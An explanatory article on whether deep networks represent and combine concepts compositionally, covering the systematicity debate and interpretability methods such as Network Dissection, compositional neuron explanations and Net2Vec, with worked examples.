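# Testing whether deep networks represent and combine concepts compositionally

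## What it means for a network to combine concepts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on example data. Deep networks, which stack many layers of simple computing elements, include nearly all current image recognisers and language models. Compositionality, a term from the study of language, is the property of building complex things out of simpler, reusable ones. A network is compositional to the extent that it encodes concepts such as "red" and "square" separately and can combine them in ways that were absent from its training data. No training set covers every combination a network will encounter in use, so it matters which networks have this property and to what degree.

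A small network could be trained to name the colour and shape of a single object in a picture. Three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle) give nine combinations. Suppose the training pictures show all of them except the blue circle. The blue circle is then a held-out combination, which is new to the network even though its colour and shape each appear in training, for example in blue squares and red circles. If the network still names both correctly, it has shown compositional generalisation.

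### Units, activations and probes

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) describes a network in terms that still apply. A network consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs some function of the total, called its activation. Units are usually arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each unit is a filter. A filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the image and produces a map of activations, one for each position.

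A layer's representation of a picture is the vector of activations of all the units in that layer when the network processes the picture. A concept is a property or kind that people can label in the input, such as "red" or "circle". People supply these labels, so a trained network may not contain anything that corresponds to them.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to look for a correspondence. They freeze the network, show it pictures labelled "red" or "not red", record a layer's activation vector *a* for each one, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for the red pictures and negative for the rest. If the probe then sorts new pictures correctly, a weighted sum of the layer's activations can recover information about redness, but the network may not use that information. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de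 Souza and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this literature, points out that probes can recover properties that have no bearing on how well the network does its task, even properties that are only random noise in the input.

A layer can represent "red" in more than one way. The simplest is to give each concept its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a local representation in *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern of activity across several units, and each unit helps represent several concepts.

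### The systematicity argument and the reply to it

The principle of compositionality, often credited to Gottlob Frege, holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a word must contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. This is why we can infer that a red square is red. The inference would fail if "red" meant one thing before a noun and another on its own.

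Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks (then called connectionist models) starts from the observation that native speakers of English who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand certain others. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily understand one sentence but not the other, because each entry can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that speakers must build sentences out of constituents, which the two sentences about John share. They extend the argument to thought, including that of animals. They think it unlikely, for example, that an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but never learn to choose the one in which the triangle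 is larger.

A network might have one node that stands for "red square" and another that stands for "red circle". The researcher's labels share the word "red", but the nodes themselves have no part in common. A network can contain either node without the other, so gaps in ability should be common in networks of this kind, and Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not such a network at the level of thought.

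Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to draw all the right inferences, and that it might even implement a system of symbols. They objected that the same architecture would equally allow a network with gaps in its inferences, which is a narrower claim than that networks cannot behave systematically.

Smolensky (1988) replied that the argument works only against models with one unit per item. In a distributed code, a mental state is a pattern of activity, and patterns can have parts. Pylyshyn had proposed in a debate that subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee" leaves a pattern for coffee. Smolensky accepted this method but noted that the remainder includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee as found in a cup. Starting from a can or a tree would leave a different remainder. The constituents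 are real but approximate, and context changes them. He thought a family resemblance between the coffee patterns was enough for later processing to treat them alike.

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized a version of the idea that a concept need only stay similar, not identical, across contexts. In their example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference requires "slower than" to be the same relation throughout, and nobody had explained what kind of similarity would preserve it. Their objection is fair, but it makes the dispute measurable. If a network's pattern for "red" differs slightly between red squares and red circles, whether the difference does any harm depends on its size and on what later layers do with it.

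Smolensky also answered with a construction, the tensor product method, set out in 1987 in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. It assigns one activity vector to each element of a structure and another to each position, multiplies each element's vector by the vector of its position, and adds up the products. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a simple operation recovers the element in any position. This showed that a distributed code can be designed to have recoverable constituents. The evidence on whether ordinary training produces anything similar is recent. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, found that tensor products closely approximate representations in small trained networks and in seven large language models. When they edited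 the representations inside one of those models, GPT-OSS, according to the structure they had found, its behaviour changed as predicted about 90 per cent of the time. This is far from what a store of memorised phrases would produce, but it also falls short of an exact symbol system.

### Three claims that people run together

"The network is compositional" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Several units together carry one concept, and each of those units serves other concepts as well. This is a distributed code.
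- (b) The network assembles its representation of a combination from representations of the parts, by one rule that holds for every combination. Call this a composed representation.
- (c) The network behaves correctly on held-out combinations. This is compositional generalisation.

A network's representation of an input is compositional if it can be computed from the representations of the input's parts. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, writes this as *f(x) = f(x_a) \* f(x_b)*, where *f* maps inputs to representations, *x_a* and *x_b* are the parts of *x*, and the star is an operation that combines two representations. He also proves that if the star can be any operation and every combination has its own description, every network passes, because one can define the star as whatever operation produces the network's actual representations. A tester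 therefore has to choose a restricted rule beforehand. The usual choice is addition, under which the vector for a red square should equal a "red" vector plus a "square" vector.

Suppose, then, that training has left our network with a layer of eight units, one for each combination in the training pictures. One unit comes on for red squares, another for red circles, and so on. A linear probe for "red" does perfectly on those eight combinations: it puts a weight of 1 on the three red units, 0 on the other five, and a threshold halfway. "Red" is therefore spread over three units, and the red-square unit serves both "red" and "square". That is a distributed code by the definition above. Yet nothing in this layer combines. If colour and shape vectors added up, the difference between a red square and a red triangle would equal the difference between a blue square and a blue triangle, since both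 would be "square" minus "triangle". Here the two differences do not involve a single unit in common. And for a blue circle there is no unit at all. The network is Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, and it passes the probe. (A probe would do equally well on the nonsense category "red square or green triangle".)

A network can encode a concept across many units without combining it with other concepts, as the eight-unit phrase book does. Methods such as Net2Vec, which fits a concept vector across all the filters of a layer, can show that many filters encode one concept, but that isn't evidence that the network combines concepts.

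A network can also have a composed representation that generalises without using a distributed code. Suppose a layer has six units, one for each colour and one for each shape. A red square switches on the "red" and "square" units, so its vector is exactly the sum of the vectors for red and square. If the output layer reads the colour from the colour units and the shape from the shape units, the network will name a blue circle correctly even if none appeared in training. The code is not distributed because each concept sits in a single unit.

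Composed representations do not guarantee correct behaviour. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a probabilistic model that represents colour and shape as distinct properties and explicitly combines them, but has learned a strong prior for red over blue. Suppose red is 45 times as common as blue in the training data, and a blue circle in poor light gives evidence that favours blue by 10 to 1. The odds still favour red by 4.5 to 1, so the model outputs "red circle". It combines colour and shape correctly, but its prior outweighs the evidence. Lepori and colleagues conclude that poor scores on held-out combinations cannot by themselves distinguish a system that composes from one that matches templates, so their experiments look inside the network.

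McCoy and colleagues describe another way the same mismatch can arise. A network might arrange its representations compositionally only for the combinations it has seen in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that stores one vector per word in a table and adjusts the vectors during training. These vectors seemed to obey sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving roughly "queen". If the word "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would never have moved its vector into place. Likewise, our network might hold eight additive vectors and produce something arbitrary for the blue circle. The fault here is in the representation of the new combination, whereas in the example from Lepori and colleagues that representation is sound and the network makes the wrong decision afterwards.

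Vegner and colleagues discuss a transformer (the design behind most language models) that Kobayashi and colleagues trained in 2024 on a task that combined hidden variables in different ways. The experimenters could decode these variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new combinations. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

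A network can give correct answers without composing representations. A contrived network could, for example, memorise the eight training combinations and output "blue circle" for anything unfamiliar. If blue circle is the only combination held out for the test, the network scores 100 per cent. Holding out several combinations rules out this trick, but subtler ones still work. Some researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to score well on SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands.

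Andreas tested for composition in networks that had developed their own codes. He trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker sees two objects, each with a colour and a shape, and sends a short string of characters from which a listener must reconstruct them. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. He then measured how far each speaker's messages departed from a compositional code. Two of the codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96, which made the second clearly more compositional, but their listeners did about equally well on the new pairs, with rewards of 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1. Across all the runs, the more compositional codes had a smaller gap between training and test performance. They also tended to have lower rewards overall, largely because some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw, which fits a compositional rule perfectly but tells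 the listener nothing. The code with the larger error may also compose by a rule that Andreas's measure did not allow, and the experiment cannot exclude that.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would resist this last distinction, because they hold that fully systematic behaviour requires systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues say that a clear counterexample would be a major theoretical result. The requirement may hold for a network that handles every combination, but no test covers every combination, so in practice a good score doesn't show whether the network's representations are systematic.

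Networks whose representations are compositional also tend to generalise to new combinations of familiar concepts. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), small transformers were trained on SCAN-like commands, and a measure of compositional structure in their representations predicted accuracy on held-out combinations. Training that penalised departures from such structure improved that accuracy when the data were noisy (p = 0.023). It is less clear when such structure is enough for generalisation, and *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) treats the exact conditions as an open problem.

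### The order of the tests

The tests build on one another. Researchers must find the vectors for "red" and "square" before they can check whether those vectors combine by addition, and removing part of a network is informative only if the network already shows some behaviour that the removal could disrupt.

| Test | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|
| Match single units to labelled concepts | Distributed code: does one unit do the job, or do several share it? |
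| Fit a concept vector across all the units of a layer (Net2Vec) | Distributed code: how many units does a concept need? |
| Compare the representation of a combination with the sum of its parts | Composed representation |
| Show several objects at once and check which property goes with which object | Composed representation, when the same parts can pair up in different ways |
| Hold out combinations in training and test on them | Compositional generalisation |
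| Remove units or weights and see which behaviour suffers | The link between representation and behaviour: does the network use the parts it encodes? |

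## Labelling single units with concepts and logical formulas

The simplest place to look for a concept such as "red" is a single unit, since a local representation would encode the concept there. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this search so that it can be run on every unit of an image network, and the later methods in this section build on it.

### The Network Dissection procedure

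The procedure needs a probe dataset, a set of labelled inputs used to find which units respond to which concepts. Bau and colleagues built one called Broden ("broadly and densely labelled") by merging five existing image collections. Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and eleven colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The other labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

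1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record each unit's activation map.
2. For each unit *k*, find the threshold *T_k* that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, counted over all the images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label map by interpolating between neighbouring values, because the activation maps are coarser than the images.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T_k*. These pixels are the unit's mask for image *x*, written *M_k(x)*.
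5. For each concept *c*, compare the masks with *L_c(x)*, the pixels that have the label *c*, by computing *IoU(k, c) = Σ|M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|*, where both sums run over the images.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the "dog" labels cover 3,000, and 800 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 3,200 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25, which would be a very good score. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, singles out units for buses and aeroplanes in two of the deeper networks because they score above 0.25.

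The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues found that moving it changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. The 0.5 per cent threshold caps the score for common concepts. If a mask covers 0.5 per cent of all pixels and lies entirely inside a concept that covers 12.5 per cent, its IoU is 0.5/12.5, or 0.04. A unit that responded strongly only to sky could therefore fail to count as a sky detector if the images contained enough sky. The exact cap varies because Bau and colleagues compute each score only on images that have labels of the same type as the concept. A unit will also score badly if it responds to something that Broden has no label for.

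Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. They showed paid online raters 15 images with the regions that most strongly activated a unit, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The units came from AlexNet, an early deep image network that they had trained to recognise types of scene. The check covered only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of phrases written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, since Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect.

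### Rotating the axes of a layer

With 1,197 labels to choose from, some label might fit almost any pattern of activity. Earlier research had found single units no more interpretable than random mixtures of units. If that were right, labelling a single unit would tell us little about how the network organises its concepts.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation *Q* to the layer's activation vectors, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by applying *Q*'s inverse. They then repeated the procedure on the mixtures. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two trained networks, one for scenes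 and one for objects, and the number of detected concepts fell in both networks.

The mixtures had the same 1,197 labels available and matched far fewer of them, so the labels on the original units cannot all be due to chance. Training does align some concepts with single units, but this doesn't show that the network needs the alignment. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a scene network on rotated activations and got an accuracy of 51.7 per cent, against 51.9 per cent without the rotation. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy was 50.5 per cent, compared with about 50.0 per cent without it.

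Rotation also has no effect on whether a layer composes by addition. If the vector for a red square is the sum of a "red" vector and a "square" vector, it is still their sum after rotation, since *Q(r + s) = Qr + Qs*. A rotation could therefore remove four fifths of a layer's detectors without changing its additive structure. Counting detectors measures how local the code is, and a layer with very few may still encode the same concepts across many units, where fitting a concept vector could recover them.

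### From single labels to formulas

Even when a unit is interpretable, one word may describe it badly. Network Dissection labels unit 106 of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, "bullring". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) shows that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields, but not to football fields. To describe such units, Mu and Andreas replaced single labels with logical formulas.

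A formula combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and applying the same operations to each pixel's labels gives the formula's region in an image. For example, the region for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contains every pixel labelled "water" or "river" that is not also labelled "blue". Scoring works as before, with the formula's region in place of *L_c(x)*.

Mu and Andreas had too many possible formulas to try them all. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of length three alone. They used a beam search, which first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of the ten with every other concept in every permitted way, scores the results, and keeps the ten best again, repeating until the formulas reach the maximum length. The search discards any formula outside the top ten, even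 if adding one more concept would have given it the highest score.

Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels. It rose with formula length to 0.099 at length ten, then improved little with longer formulas. For unit 106, the IoU rose from 0.05 with "bullring" alone to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten.

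They then read the length-ten formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged 69 per cent of them meaningful. The other 31 per cent were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some concepts that had nothing to do with one another. The 88 meaningful units divided as follows:

- 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as several kinds of tower or several things found in bathrooms.
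- 28 had formulas whose words do not obviously belong together but whose images share a visual pattern. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which picks out vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails.
- 10 had formulas of the form "A AND NOT B", as in the case of water that is not blue.

The "vertical rails" unit shows how much the classification depends on the reader. Someone who looked only at the words would have called the unit polysemantic. It moved into the other group only because someone looked at the images and was willing to see rails in them.

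Longer formulas also made the units look more distinct. With single labels, only 42 per cent of the labels in use belonged to just one unit. At length three the figure was 97 per cent, and at length ten no two units shared a formula. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units specialise. But some of the effect must come from having billions of possible formulas, because two units are then unlikely to get exactly the same one even if they behave almost identically.

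### Interpretable units and accuracy

Mu and Andreas also asked whether the network does better when its interpretable units are active. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. In the scene network, this accuracy rose with the unit's IoU (r = 0.31).

They repeated the analysis on a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correlation was negative and stronger (r = −0.60), so the better a formula described a unit, the worse the network did when that unit was active.

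The correlations have opposite signs because the available concepts differed between the tasks. In the scene task they were objects, parts and colours, the kinds of features needed to recognise a kitchen or a coast. In the language task they were the presence of common words, parts of speech, and the share of words the two sentences have in common. No short formula over these language features amounts to sound inference, so a unit that fits one closely is probably a crude shortcut. For example, one unit responds when the second sentence contains "nobody" and pushes the network towards "contradiction". The negative correlation was also strongest when Mu and Andreas allowed only the shortest formulas, which fits this explanation. A high IoU therefore means that a unit matches something in the researcher's vocabulary, but whether that is desirable depends on which concepts the vocabulary contains.

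The positive correlation for scenes is limited evidence that the interpretable units contribute to accuracy. Photographs with large, clearly visible objects could be easier both for people to label and for the network to classify, which could produce the correlation even if the units contributed nothing.

More direct evidence comes from a few inputs that Mu and Andreas edited by hand. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network switched from "follows" to "contradiction", although the right answer for the new pair was "neither". In the scene network, the unit for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", as it did in several other networks. These cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often a formula predicts what a network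 will do. An edited image can also affect many units at once, so ablation, which removes a unit and leaves the input unchanged, is a cleaner test.

### How much the formulas explain

Allowing longer formulas can only raise the best attainable score or leave it unchanged, because every single label is also a formula of length one. Some increase would therefore be expected even for units that had learned nothing. Mu and Andreas report that the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but interpreting it requires knowing how much the score would rise for such units.

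A rough calculation gives the IoU expected by chance for a formula fixed in advance. If the formula's region covers a share *c* of all pixels and a mask covers a share *p* at random, their expected intersection is *pc* and their expected union is *p + c − pc*. The IoU is therefore about *pc/(p + c − pc)*, which is never more than *p*. With the usual threshold *p* is 0.005, so even the mean IoU for single labels is more than ten times the chance level. However, the search picks the best of a huge number of formulas, and a mask consists of a limited number of patches rather than thousands of independent pixels, so lucky matches will be better than the calculation suggests. A proper baseline would run the same search on units without any learned function. For single labels, the rotation experiment comes close to this.

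For formulas, the nearest equivalent is a check by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They ran the search on untrained networks, and it kept returning the same few kinds of formula, mostly unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey" or colours joined to very common things such as sky. They call these default labels. A trained unit with such a formula has probably not specialised in anything, so its formula can be discarded. The check does not show how much of the 0.099 comes from the search itself.

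Even at face value, an IoU of 0.099 leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. For formulas of length three on ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found that, on average, only 15 per cent of the area where a unit responded most strongly lay inside its formula's region, and the unit responded strongly to only 18 per cent of that region. The cap on IoU for common concepts can't explain the 15 per cent figure, since a mask wholly inside a large region would score 100 per cent on that measure. Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained behaviour could be noise, mistakes by the unit, or responses to concepts that Broden lacks.

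The word "compositional" in the method's name can mislead, because it describes the researcher's formula, while the unit itself outputs one number per position. A long formula is therefore not a sign that the network composes its representations. The red-square unit in the eight-unit phrase book would get the formula "red AND square" with a perfect score, although that layer does not compose. In the six-unit layer, which does, every unit gets a one-word label. A formula that joins unrelated things with OR is evidence that the unit is polysemantic, which bears on whether the code is distributed. Labels for single units cannot settle whether the layer builds "red square" out of "red" and "square", because that depends on how its units behave together.

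### Weaker activations

Both methods look only at the strongest 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the search to the whole range. They used a standard clustering method to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five groups by size, then looked for the best formula of length three for each group. Because this requires five searches per unit, they also found a way to estimate a formula's IoU before computing it. That cut the number of formulas they had to score in full from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

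On ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.27 for the weakest group and 0.09 for the strongest, but the higher score for weak activations does not mean their labels are better. In the weakest group, 93 per cent of units had default labels. A wide range of activations covers much of every image, and large regions overlap by chance. By the calculation above, two random regions that each cover 40 per cent of the pixels have an IoU of 0.25. The least informative labels have the highest scores in the study, so scores from different ranges are not comparable without a baseline for each range.

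The middle and upper groups are more informative. For some units the formulas become more specific as activation increases. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets throughout, but in increasingly narrow settings. Unit 368 has unrelated formulas at different levels, with windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its formulas were related in every range. About 85 per cent were polysemantic, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found at the top of the range. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective and the figure only indicative, but the gap is so large that a researcher who looks only at peak activations will probably overestimate how many units represent a single concept.

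### Better searches and larger vocabularies

Low scores might also result from the beam search, which can discard the start of the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) avoids this problem for short formulas with an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best one. For each partial formula, the algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the IoU of its best extension. It discards a partial formula only when its upper bound is below another's lower bound, so it never discards the start of the best formula. For formulas of length three over the Broden concepts, this took about as long as an ordinary beam search.

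They compared the results with those of a beam search that kept five formulas at each step (Mu and Andreas kept ten). Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9 per cent of units in ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet-161, a deeper network. It always found the optimal formula when the probe dataset had no overlapping labels.

These misses lowered the scores only slightly. Among the units where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the mean IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. A poor search can therefore give a unit the wrong description, but it doesn't explain why the scores are low. An optimal search needs a chance baseline just as much, because it improves the detection of accidental matches as much as real ones.

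Another possible cause is the vocabulary. Labelling every pixel by hand is expensive, so researchers have been limited to the concepts in the few existing datasets. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human labels with those from a segmentation model that can mark any concept a user names. On a scene network, where human labels were available for comparison, the formulas for the strongest activations had a mean IoU of 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with the human ones.

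However, the two sets of labels often led to different formulas. For the strongest activations, they agreed on only 56 per cent of the concepts. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". In others the segmentation model was wrong, as when it labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

The benefit is clearer where no suitable human labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network that identifies species of birds. With an ordinary set of labelled scenes as the probe dataset, one of the best-matched concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That score is excellent by the usual standard, but it explains almost nothing about how the network recognises birds. La Rosa and Gilpin also generated formulas using bird photographs and a list of concepts suited to the task. Participants in a 100-person study rated these formulas 4.30 out of 5 for relevance,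 against 1.51 for formulas from the scene labels. The ratings for how well the concepts matched the highlighted regions were much closer, at 3.32 and 3.17.

Users can also add concepts after looking at a unit. One unit in the scene network had a formula about brand names, and its score rose once the list of concepts included shop windows. Adding concepts this way is a sensible way to fill gaps in the vocabulary, but it can also fit the vocabulary to the unit, so the new formula needs to be tested on images not used to choose it.

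### Testing whether a label is right

Researchers have used many scores to judge labels for units, and the choice of score matters a great deal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of them. It illustrates the problem using the example of a unit that responds to pets and six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

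| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU identifies "pet" as the right label. The first score does not distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad, and the second does not distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

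Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any score. Both start from a correct label for a unit. One test makes the label too narrow by deleting half of its positive examples at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding random inputs until the number of positive examples doubles. A usable score should fall in both cases, and to pass, it had to do so for more than 90 per cent of units, both real and simulated. Five scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

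The most common check is probably to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This check failed because it amounts to the first score in the table, which did not fall for any unit when the label became too broad. Bau and colleagues collected human ratings of this kind. The 71 per cent approval therefore shows that the labels suited the strongest activations, but a rater would have had no reason to reject "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

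Another way to test a label is to generate new images from it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives the label to a text-to-image model and compares the unit's responses to the generated pictures with its responses to ordinary ones. The main score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more, so 0.5 is chance. For output units, whose correct labels are known, true labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random labels between 0.44 and 0.49. On hidden units, MILAN, a method that describes units in free text, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 depending on the network, which is often no better than a random label. Two other methods mostly scored above 0.8. MILAN tends to produce vague descriptions such as "white areas", and the image generator may also contribute to its low scores, since such descriptions are hard to draw.

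Generated pictures of dogs can show that a unit responds to dogs, but not that it also responds to cars. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both of the scores used in CoSy fail the test with deleted examples, which means they favour labels that are too narrow. A label can therefore get a perfect score even if it names only one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to.

IoU passes both tests, but it gives the same score to any two formulas that pick out the same pixels. In La Rosa and Gilpin's work on optimal search, beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This label suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset contains both. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU and does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

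IoU is also less accurate than another score that passed, the correlation between activation and concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score identifies the right label for units whose function is already known, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, and IoU scored 0.81. They suggest that IoU is less accurate because its threshold reduces each activation to "strong" or "not strong", and no single cut-off suits every unit. Correlation uses the actual values, including the weaker activations that Network Dissection discards.

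## Fitting a concept vector across many units: Net2Vec

The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, while Broden has labels for more than a thousand concepts, so most concepts would have no filter if each filter stood for only one. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) take this as a reason to study filters in combination. Their method fits a concept vector, with one weight per filter in a layer, so that the weighted filters together detect the concept. The gap between this vector's score and the best single filter's score indicates how distributed the concept's code is.

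### Segmentation and classification

Fong and Vedaldi mostly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled by the objects in them. They used 1,189 of Broden's 1,197 concepts, dropping eight that appeared in no validation images. Only 682 of the remaining concepts have pixel labels, so the method has two versions. Segmentation marks where the concept is in an image, and classification decides whether the image contains it.

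Segmentation starts from Network Dissection's threshold *T_k* for each filter *k*, so at any given position the filter either fires or does not. The predicted mask for image *x* is

*M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])*

where *A_k(x)* is the filter's activation map, the bracketed term is 1 where the filter fires and 0 elsewhere, and *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))* turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if this number is above one half, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is positive. The score is the IoU between the resulting mask and the labelled pixels.

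Training leaves the network frozen and adjusts only the concept vector's weights. It minimises a size-weighted cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the right answer falls. (The formula printed in the paper omits the logarithms that cross-entropy requires.) Most concepts fill only a small part of an image, so without the size weighting a vector could keep its penalty low by predicting background everywhere. If a concept fills 5 per cent of its images on average, each of its pixels counts 19 times as much as a background pixel.

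Fong and Vedaldi train and score each segmentation vector only on images that contain the concept. The "dog" vector therefore learns to separate dogs from their surroundings, but nothing penalises it for responding to a cat in a picture without a dog.

The classification version has no thresholds. It averages each filter's activation over all positions, written *Ā_k(x)*, and computes

*f(x; w, b) = σ(b + Σ_k w_k · Ā_k(x))*

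where *b* is a constant fitted along with the weights. Here the training images do include pictures without the concept, drawn as often as pictures with it. The validation set is balanced too, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi first fit weights for the whole layer. They then keep the *F* filters whose weights are largest in absolute value and fit new weights for those alone. The refit is necessary because the original weights were fit jointly with those of the dropped filters.

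### A worked example

Suppose a concept fills pixels 1 to 4 of a six-pixel image, and a layer has three filters. Filter A fires on pixels 1 and 2, B on pixels 3 to 5, and C on pixels 5 and 6.

| Pixel | Concept present | A | B | C | 2A + 2B − 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
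| 6 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Alone, A covers two of the four concept pixels and nothing else, so its IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. B covers two concept pixels and one background pixel, so its IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. C scores 0. With weights of 2, 2 and −3, the weighted sum is positive on exactly pixels 1 to 4, and the IoU is 1.0.

C never fires on the concept, but without it A and B together can reach at most 0.8, because B's error on pixel 5 remains. A search for the single filter that best matches the concept would rank C last. The example also shows that a concept vector differs from the activity the concept produces, because C has the largest weight in the vector but does not fire on any pixel of the concept. The weights describe a detector for the concept, which matters when people add concept vectors together.

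### How many filters a concept needs

On average, the fitted combinations beat the best single filters in both tasks, starting from the first layer. Colours gained up to fourfold, although one might expect a single early filter to capture them. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, report gains for individual concepts of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy.

The best single filter for dogs or trains also has an IoU of zero on a large share of the images that contain them, often because its activation never reaches the threshold. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked images by how strongly they activate the best filter for trains, the first image of a train came 27th. Most of the top images for the fitted vector did show trains or similar-looking objects, such as buses.

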